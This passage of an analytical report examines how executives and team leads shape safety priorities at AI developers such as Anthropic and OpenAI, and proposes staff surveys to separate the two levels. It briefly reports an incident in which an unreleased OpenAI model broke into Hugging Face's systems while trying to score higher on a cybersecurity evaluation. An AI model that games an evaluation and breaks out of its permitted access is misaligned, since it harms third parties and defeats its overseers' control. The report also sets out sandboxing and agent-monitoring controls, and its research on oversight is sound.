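Management can also influence researchers through their colleagues. After two costly accidents in 2005, the Swiss university EPFL had every research unit nominate one of its members as a safety coordinator. *Measuring the Safety Climate of Academic Laboratories to Improve Safety Behaviours* reports that the coordinators improved the flow of safety information between laboratories and safety officers. In *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*, Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik describe a movement of safety teams led by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The movement began in 2012,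 when Dow Chemical looked for ways to strengthen academic safety culture from the bottom up.

### Harm that is rare or comes late

Minor injuries are frequent enough in a factory to warn a careless group, but a research team may get no such warning. If a team takes a shortcut 200 times a year and it causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance of no accident in five years. The team's safety record would then look the same as a careful team's. If the harm comes years later and somewhere else, the team may never connect it with the shortcut.

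AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* describes this problem in university laboratories. Experiments there are small and occasional and involve few people, so serious accidents are rarer than in industry. Some students and staff therefore conclude that the hazards are minor. In Schröder and colleagues' survey, researchers who thought their experiments were low-risk were less likely to wear protective equipment.

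When accidents are rare, staff rely more on how people react to their work. Supervisors react most often, so they should have more influence on daily habits. But a lax supervisor also goes uncorrected for longer, because executives don't see injuries either. Executives can partly make up for this by funding audits, tests and near-miss reports, which reveal unsafe work before it harms anyone.

### Which parts of the model researchers have tested

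Zohar and Luria's model has the most support in hospitals, where unit climate and hospital climate both predicted what observers later saw nurses do. For university laboratories, there is evidence that both the head of the group and management matter, but it comes from self-reports that don't compare the two. The surveys of software developers measured the climate of the whole organization. Ayalon and colleagues' survey items name only "management", so a developer could have had a team lead or the chief executive in mind.

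None of these studies traced a priority from executives through supervisors to the observed behaviour of researchers or engineers. None tested whether detailed procedures bring research groups closer to company policy, as they seemed to do in the plants. An effect in the same direction is plausible in research groups, but its size is unknown.

There is even less evidence from experiments. *The effects of leadership on patient safety culture in health care*, a 2026 review, includes a study of a leadership programme at a Danish psychiatric department, where 358 staff answered a survey before the programme and 325 answered one afterwards. The share of frontline staff with positive attitudes rose by at least 5% on several measures, including safety climate and perceptions of unit management. For software, *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)* (2024) proposes borrowing group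 norms and other methods from high-risk industries, but notes that researchers have not yet studied how well its framework works in that field. A company with a few dozen research teams could repeat Zohar and Polachek's feedback trial, using code reviews or safety tests in place of the factory audit.

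## Who sets working priorities at AI developers

At the invented plant, executives choose the machines and the supervisor decides what counts as a jam. Decisions are probably divided similarly at AI developers, where executives decide whether to train a model and a team lead decides whether a strange test result needs a second look. The evidence is much better for executives than for team leads. Companies publish documents on who can approve or stop a release, but no published study appears to have measured safety climate by team at an AI developer, so accounts of what research managers do from day to day rest mostly on inference.

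### Who can start, stop or release a model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives one of the more detailed accounts in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead.

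After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Team leads and research managers have no formal role in this procedure, although some are presumably among the experts.

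OpenAI also leaves the final decision to executives. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. This arrangement may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

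The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to overrule the advisory group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

A company can limit its executives' discretion by writing down in advance when it will stop developing or deploying a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies' policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Some companies have since loosened these conditions. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that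 it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A pause now depends more on executives' judgment at the time, so their real priorities matter more.

Anthropic made the change partly because the old commitment gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive could also affect the people who run the tests. A researcher who has to say whether a result crosses that threshold knows how much a "yes" would hurt the company, even if no manager mentions it.

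### Computing power and people

Executives also control most of the resources that safety work needs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A team lead can argue for more monitoring but is unlikely to control a budget of that size. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The article attributes the pause to the company, not a named person, but a decision that large almost certainly required senior approval.

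At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must monitor whether the Responsible Scaling Policy gets sufficient resources. Anthropic does not define "sufficient" as a number of staff or a share of computing power. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a minimum would protect a safety team's budget from executives who later want the money for something else.

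Reorganizations can change who directs safety work without changing any written policy. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If members of such a team moved to product groups, their reviews might depend on managers with release dates to meet. It is unclear whether that happened at OpenAI.

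### What team leads can decide

Anthropic's October 2024 review of the first year of its policy gives a rare view of decisions made by the teams doing the work. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for measuring what a model can do, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best one. Teams finished another set of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline because they had used the time to improve their methods. Anthropic considered the effect on safety minimal and later extended the deadline to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

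The company does not say who made these choices, but executives had set the deadline, and people much closer to the tests must have chosen the methods. The late evaluations are a small example of people putting quality ahead of schedule when the two conflicted.

Choices about method can determine what executives find out. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 trials. The chance of seeing it at least once is

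with 200 trials: 1 − (499/500)^200 ≈ 33%

with 2,000 trials: 1 − (499/500)^2000 ≈ 98%

A lead who stops testing after 200 trials because the release is due on Friday will probably tell executives that the tests found no problem. The executives may then approve, in good faith, a release they would have delayed if they had known about the behaviour.

Problems that do appear can still fail to reach executives. Suppose researchers mention 80% of odd results to their lead, the lead has someone investigate 70% of those, and the lead then reports 80% of the real problems found. Executives hear about only 45% of the real problems (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). If the lead had 95% of the results investigated and reported 95% of the real problems found, executives would hear about 72%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how a lead can influence a release without any authority to approve or stop it.

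Judgment matters most where tests don't give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling out this capability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A vague test probably gives research managers more discretion, as less formalized work seemed to give supervisors in the 36 plants.

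Staff can sometimes get around a manager who ignores a problem. At Anthropic, they can anonymously report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, so a researcher may notice if they omit a known problem.

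These channels work best for reporting broken rules. If no rule sets the number of trials, a researcher whose lead stops after 200 has no violation to report. The lead's judgment probably has the most influence on such decisions.

The published frameworks contain little about what earns praise or a good review. Executives presumably set the general criteria, and direct managers apply them. Reviews seemed to matter for injuries in the Saskatchewan organizations, so it would be useful to know whether a research manager at an AI developer gets credit for delaying a model over a doubtful test.

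| Decision | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a major training run | Executives | Company statements |
| Releasing a model | Executives, on advice from staff | Published frameworks |
| Computing budgets, headcount, reorganizations | Executives | Partly documented, partly inferred |
| What a risk report contains | Shared: experts draft it, executives approve it | Published policy at Anthropic |
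| How an evaluation works and how long it runs | Shared: executives set deadlines and budgets, teams choose methods | Partly documented, partly inferred |
| Which problems reach executives | Shared: leads pass them on, and staff can sometimes go around leads | Channels documented, leads' role inferred |
| Whether anyone follows up an odd result | Team leads and researchers | Inferred |
| What earns praise or a good review | Team leads, within company rules | Inferred |

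Some decisions may move from the bottom of this table towards the middle. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the company's view that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a requirement, a lead would find it harder to continue a run despite an unexplained result. But the lead's team would probably supply much of the evidence, so the documentation would still depend on which results the team had followed up.

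### What staff have said in public

Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Leike was a research manager, so this is a supervisor's account of the executives above him. He clearly gave safety high priority but could not provide the computing power his team needed. In reply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

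In *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had left the company after about a year, gave a more favourable account of daily work there. He compared its researchers to "mini-executives" who largely chose their own problems. He thought safety got more attention than outside critics might expect, mostly for practical risks such as abuse and help with biological weapons. He also wrote that top executives regularly joined staff discussions on Slack.

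If French-Owen is right, team leads at OpenAI may influence daily work less than factory supervisors do. Researchers with that much freedom decide many things themselves, and executives who talk to staff directly don't need leads to pass on their priorities. But this is one engineer's impression, and he worked on a coding product rather than tests for dangerous capabilities.

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as chief scientists and co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, comparing the coming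 "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

The statement shows that many staff worried about the pace of the whole industry, but it is much weaker evidence of how their own executives or managers treated safety. It also can't show whether staff feel free to disagree with a boss, since signing was probably easier for people whose bosses had signed too. Critics objected that the industry was asking the US government to stop work that the industry could stop itself. That objection applies much more to the executives who signed than to the researchers, who can't pause a training run.

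The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have given favourable accounts of their own decisions. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that many recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. Both men have an interest in making their companies look responsible. But if Amodei is right about recruits, many of Anthropic's staff cared about safety before they joined, so their concern for it would depend less on executives or supervisors.

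Outside critics have focused on executives too. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards. He welcomed temporary changes of pace as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic indicated that it might go further and pointed out that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for coordination. Adler was talking about the whole industry, but his point about predictability fits the army study's finding on consistent leaders.

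None of these accounts describes how a particular team lead handled a conflict between safety and a deadline. No public staff survey appears to cover this either. The Future of Life Institute conducted a survey, but companies answered it rather than individual employees.

The gap doesn't show that team leads handle safety well or have little influence. Journalists have more reason to quote an employee's opinion of Altman than of an unknown research manager, and employees may not want to accuse their own boss in public. Some may have signed agreements not to criticize their employer. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for enforcing such an agreement. Anthropic promises not to use these agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

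### Anthropic's delay and what it leaves to managers

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human values and intentions. No safety or security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

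Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects focused on alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models.

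No team lead could have made these decisions. A team lead might delay a training run for a day because of a bug, but can't reassign 100 people from other teams or keep a finished product off the market. A long pause could also set back the whole company. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its competitors, six weeks would be almost half of that lead.

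The delay affects safety directly because the next model's pretraining can't begin during those weeks, whatever managers think of the decision. It may also affect safety through managers, by showing them that executives will give up time for it. Because safety and speed conflicted here, staff should learn more about executives' priorities from the decision than from another speech about responsibility. Nobody has published evidence of how Anthropic's staff interpreted the decision.

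Managers still have to turn the decision into daily work. The leads of the expanded alignment projects can give the newcomers serious problems, or treat them as visitors who will soon return to their old teams. If promotions later go mainly to people who stayed on the frontier teams, staff may conclude that the reassignment was a penalty. Executives can prevent some of this through promotion rules, but they won't see most of the conversations in which a lead makes one kind of work sound more important.

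The conflict between safety and speed will also return in January. "At least six weeks" allows for a longer delay, and executives will presumably decide whether security and alignment have improved enough to start. They will need reports from the people doing the work. A lead who knows that expensive computers are waiting to be used might describe a half-finished safeguard as nearly done. Another might report exactly what is missing, especially if the last person who did so was thanked.

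The 14-day wait leaves similar choices to managers. Two weeks could be enough for thousands of trials, but hardly any may be run if everyone is busy preparing to use the model. Executives set the length of the wait, but how much anyone learns depends on who does the testing and what they do with an odd result.

Nobody knows how much of executives' influence passes through managers at an AI developer. Even if that share is much smaller than in the 36 plants, an outsider who knows only that Anthropic delayed a model can't tell how its teams are spending the extra weeks.

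### When a team lead directs AI agents as well as people

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction, do much of this work. A team lead may therefore direct more agents than people, but the research on supervisors covers only the supervision of people.

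An agent's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and what the surrounding software allows it to do, so the wording of a standing instruction should matter more than it does for a human member of the team. The lead's bad mood should matter less, because an agent doesn't hope for a promotion or worry about getting the worst shift.

Directing AI agents could make practice more consistent. A factory supervisor can waive a rule with a few words that nobody writes down, while a lead who wants agents to skip a test has to tell them so or change their permissions, which usually leaves a record. In this respect, directing agents resembles formalized work. But a careless instruction can also spread much faster, because hundreds of agents may follow it before anyone looks at the results.

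Agents can also cause trouble without a lax supervisor. In the Hugging Face incident, the model was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A factory worker under pressure to produce might also break a rule to reach a target, but would normally have some idea of how the boss would react. OpenAI responded by tightening sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems), network access and permissions across its research systems. Like the interlock at the invented plant, these controls limit what can go wrong whatever a particular lead does. Executives and the teams that build shared tools will therefore probably gain influence as agents do more of the work.

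Leads will also see a smaller share of what their teams produce. Suppose a team makes 40 code changes each week and the lead reads ten closely. If agents raise the total to 400 and the lead still reads ten, the share falls from 25% to 2.5%. The lead's choice of which ten to read and the choice of automatic checks for the other 390 then matter more than the lead's reaction to any single change.

Companies are building some of these checks centrally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before the company deploys a model internally, automated monitoring of how it uses models, and reviews of proposed code changes. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems. Executives could then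 learn that a team had skipped its tests even if the lead never told them. How much they learned would depend on who decided what the monitors look for and who read the alerts.

Agents may also weaken the link between leads and their human staff. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Many of them had begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues, and some reported fewer chances for mentoring. The survey did not measure safety climate. But if researchers talk mostly to agents, they will have fewer conversations with their lead from which to judge how the lead ranks safety, and may agree less about it.

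Each of those researchers also takes on some of a supervisor's decisions. A junior engineer who runs twenty agents decides how thoroughly they test their work, whether to spend an hour on a strange result, and when to tell the lead. On a team of eight, everyone may now make decisions that used to fall mainly to one person.

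## How a survey could separate the two levels at an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer's policy requires 2,000 trials of each test for dangerous capabilities, but one research lead runs only 200 whenever a release date is close. The lead's team knows this, but the executives probably don't. A staff survey could reveal the problem by asking about the lead and the executives separately and comparing answers across teams. Without a public survey like this, outsiders assessing risk culture have to rely on other evidence.

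### What present assessments would miss

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

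In Measure 8.3 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The Future of Life Institute's online copy lists seven example indicators of such a culture.

| Example indicator | Could it reveal the lead who stops tests early? |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | No, it concerns leaders' messages |
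| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Possibly, if someone checked each team |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Possibly, if someone checked the lead's incentives |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Only if the lead discourages concerns and the company compares teams |
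| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Only if someone reports the lead |
| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year | No |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about risks | Only if the lead punishes someone for doing so |

The list ends in "and/or", so a company can promote a healthy risk culture without running a survey. A survey could also miss the problem. If 90% of staff in 39 teams of eight are comfortable raising concerns, but only 25% of the lax lead's team of eight are, the company-wide figure is still 88%. The survey would also miss the problem if the lead's team were comfortable raising concerns and understood the framework perfectly, but the tests still stopped at 200 trials.

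Measure 8.1 comes closer to the team level. Executives can meet it by assigning responsibilities to the managers who oversee particular research areas or products. This would make it clearer who should have finished the trials, but it wouldn't show whether the trials were finished.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Three of the criteria concern culture, and together they make up 2.5% of the overall score. The table shows six of the companies.

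| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a lead who ignores the framework would not change its score. NVIDIA got its 75% partly for committing to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, and xAI earned credit on tone for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has documented.

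Besides companies' safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's indexes mainly cover whistleblowing. According to its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after the media reported on restrictive clauses in the policy. The 2026 index also covers whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, which reviewers judge from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. Sixteen of the 35 questions that the institute sent to companies concern whistleblowing policies, and five of the nine companies answered.

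The two assessments can disagree sharply. xAI has the second-highest culture score among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, yet it received an F for governance and accountability in the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture. The lax lead would probably affect a company's grade only after someone complained publicly.

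### Whether culture comes from the top

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), an earlier paper by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at the same organization, SaferAI. Campos and colleagues write that all aspects of culture are "ultimately driven by" the tone at the top, meaning what senior leaders communicate about risk and safety. They reason that senior managers make the major decisions, but people several levels below them create, influence and notice risks. Those people's everyday decisions depend on shared norms, and leaders' messages influence norms throughout the company.

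In the 36 plants, supervisors tended to score higher where top management did, which gives this view some support. But most of the variation in supervisors' scores was between groups with the same executives, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that executives drive all of culture. Staff also judge executives by what they do and reward, so messages alone are unlikely to have that much influence.

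Campos and colleagues also point out that managers at each level have incentives to report good news, so executives may learn only a small fraction of what they need to know about risks. This is a good reason to study the managers in between, since executives can't correct a team lead if they never hear about the problem.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* against treating safety culture as something a company can install, like an operating system. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people consider legitimate, but is not enough to make those actions happen. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline has accepted the cost of a delay.

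Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned about launching in the cold. They could evidently raise concerns, but NASA launched anyway. A survey should therefore cover both whether staff feel able to speak up and what happens after they do. Surveys can fail in the same way, because a company can easily add one to its procedures and change nothing else.

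### Questions about each level

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), a bank regulator, has already used some of the wording such a survey would need. In 2021, it surveyed staff at 18 banks and similar institutions. One statement was "My direct manager 'walks the talk' on risk management", while others referred to "leaders", "my part of the business" or "this organisation". But only one of the 32 core statements named the direct manager, and one statement is too few for a reliable score.

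The wording of survey questions matters because a company can encourage people to report problems while some of them still expect to suffer for it. In APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, executives and other staff gave similar answers about whether the organization encouraged them to escalate problems promptly. But executives were about 8 percentage points more likely than staff without management duties to agree that speaking up was safe.

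The items below illustrate how Zohar and Luria's approach might look at an AI developer. Nobody has tested them.

| Senior executives at this company... | My team lead or research manager... |
|---|---|
| Postpone a release when an important safety test is unfinished | Lets us finish a safety test when a release date is close |
| Provide computing power for safety tests when product teams want it too | Gives us time for safety tests when other work is urgent |
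| Act on a worrying test result even if this delays a model | Has someone investigate an odd result even if this puts us behind schedule |
| Respond to concerns from staff even when a launch is close | Passes our concerns on even when a launch is close |
| Promote people who have delayed a model for good safety reasons | Praises people who find a problem that slows the team down |

Every item names something that competes with safety, and each pair covers a similar conflict. This should make the two scores easier to compare than in the 2005 study, where the supervisor scale was more demanding. Staff would answer from 1 to 5 or choose "don't know", since many will never have seen how executives decide on a release. Without that option, they might guess from the executives' reputation.

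Researchers with several bosses also need to know whom to rate. The survey could ask who set the priorities for most of their work in the past three months, then ask them to rate that person. A third set of items about that person's manager would cover the middle of the hierarchy.

Suppose the lax lead's team gives executives 4.1 and the lead 2.4, while other teams give executives an average of 4.1 and their own leads 3.8. The problem then probably lies with the lead. If the team scored both levels low, the lead might be passing on pressure from above, or the team might be unhappy with the company as a whole.

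Small differences between teams are much weaker evidence about their leads. If answers vary as much within teams as they did in the 36 plants, the average of eight answers has a standard error of about 0.31. Even if 40 leads were equally good, chance alone would put about one team's score 0.6 points or more below average. A moderately low score is a reason to look more closely at a team, but it doesn't prove that the lead is lax.

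### Estimating the influence of executives

Estimating how much executives matter is harder than finding a lax lead. Consider a simple model of how teams behave:

team's behaviour = a + b × lead's commitment + c × executives' commitment

Teams in the same company have the same executives, so the last term is the same for every team and researchers can't separate it from the constant a. A survey of 40 teams at one company can therefore help estimate b but not c, however many people answer.

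Comparing companies works better in finance than in AI because there are more companies to compare. Libatique reports in *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services* that APRA surveyed 61 institutions and invited over 230,000 employees to take part. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A correlation between executives' scores and an outcome would be statistically significant at about 0.25 with 61 companies, but would have to reach about 0.63 with ten.

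Researchers could instead survey the same company before and after its executives make an important decision. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would have been a good opportunity. If staff had already been answering a short survey every month, researchers could have checked whether ratings of executives rose after the announcement, and whether ratings of leads rose later. If executives influence staff mainly through leads, testing should improve most in the teams whose leads' ratings rose.

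Other events could affect the ratings too, so it would help to survey a second developer over the same months. If executives' scores rose by 0.4 points at the company that delayed its model and by 0.1 at the other, the estimated effect of the delay would be 0.3 points. A pay rise at only one of the companies could still distort this estimate, however many people were surveyed. Similar results after several decisions at different companies would be more convincing than a single result. APRA sees value in repeating its survey to track changes over time.

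Comparing divisions can help when a decision affects only part of a company. When Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, some teams gained people and others lost them, so researchers could have compared how the teams' ratings changed. Comparing divisions at a single point in time is less useful. In APRA's survey, technology staff were less sure who was accountable for risks than staff in areas such as retail banking, but this difference could reflect their managers or the nature of their work. Surveying a division before and after it gets a new head would be more informative, if its team leads stay the same, though it would measure the influence of a middle manager and not of the chief executive.

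A randomized trial could test the effect of each level inside one company. Researchers could randomly assign 60 team leads to three groups of 20. The first group would get no feedback, and the second would privately learn how their teams saw their priorities, as in Zohar and Polachek's trial. The third would get the same feedback and a promise from a senior executive that careful safety work would count in their next review. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the feedback, and comparing the last two would show what the executive's promise adds.

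If team scores vary as much as they did within the plants, each comparison would have a margin of error of nearly 0.4 points. It could detect an effect as large as the 0.51 in Zohar and Polachek's trial but might miss a much smaller one. Leads may also tell each other about the promise, and staff who change teams would bring their experience into another group. Even a clear result would show the effect of only one action by one executive.

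### Anonymity and pressure to answer favourably

People who answer a survey are difficult to keep anonymous in small teams. A common safeguard is to report a team's score only if at least five members responded. In APRA's survey, 42% of staff responded at the five largest banks and 59% at the other institutions. At the first rate, only about a fifth of eight-person teams would reach five responses, and at the second, just over half would. The response rate was much higher in the 36 plants, where workers answered in sessions at work. An AI developer could likewise set aside half an hour of working time for the survey.

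Averages can also reveal one person's answer when a team changes. Suppose five people give their lead an average of 3.4, for a total of 17. One of them leaves, and the remaining four give an average of 4.0, for a total of 16. If nobody else changed their answer, the person who left must have given the lead a 1. Combining several surveys into one score would make this harder to work out.

An outside body should probably hold the survey answers, especially at a company that logs and searches its employees' work. It could tell executives how widely teams differ without naming them, and show each lead only their own team's results. This would protect staff, but executives couldn't step in when a lead ignored the results.

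Staff may also answer more favourably than they feel. Many own shares in their company, and a bad result could embarrass it. Under the EU code, a good survey result can count as a sign of a healthy risk culture, so companies have a reason to want one. Scores could then rise from year to year even if nothing else improved.

Attention checks, which tell respondents to pick a particular answer, can catch careless respondents but not those who read every question closely and flatter the boss. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* reports that 20% of respondents to the pilot survey failed the check, and APRA excluded their answers. In the later bank survey, 6 to 7% failed.

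A method called randomized response offers more protection for sensitive questions, such as "In the past three months, has your lead cut a safety test short to meet a deadline?" Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but researchers can still estimate the true share:

true share = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

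If 60% answer "yes", the true share is about 20%. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 320 respondents, but it would be almost 70 points for a team of eight, so the method can show how common the problem is in the company but not which leads are responsible.

### What to observe in place of injuries

Researchers should pair the survey ratings with an independent measure of behaviour. AI developers have nothing as convenient as a factory's record of minor injuries, but researchers could use their work records to find how many of the planned trials each team finished before a release decision, how long odd results waited to be investigated, and how often leads waived a required review. Logs of AI agents' work could also show when a lead told an agent to skip a test. Whoever collects these figures should not know the teams' survey scores.

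Such figures can mislead too. A lead who expects the company to count unfinished trials can lower the count by planning fewer trials. A team that reports many problems may have a careless lead, or one who encourages reporting. APRA considers its own survey insufficient for judging an institution's risk culture, and combines it with other information, such as reports of rule breaches. In most of the institutions, the areas with low scores were often ones where APRA had already seen a need for improvement. This suggests that staff ratings reflect real problems, although some staff may have known about APRA's criticism when they answered.

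A company could also have people outside the team add a fake but alarming result to a test run, see whether it reached the executives, and remove it before it affected a real decision. Leads would know that this happened from time to time, but not when. If nine of 20 planted results reached the executives, the company would estimate that 45% of such results reach them, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

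Twenty planted results are far too few to judge individual leads, but investigators could trace how far up each one was reported. A researcher may never have mentioned the result, the lead may have dismissed it, or a middle manager may have left it out of a summary. If it reached the executives and they did nothing, the failure was at their level rather than the team lead's.
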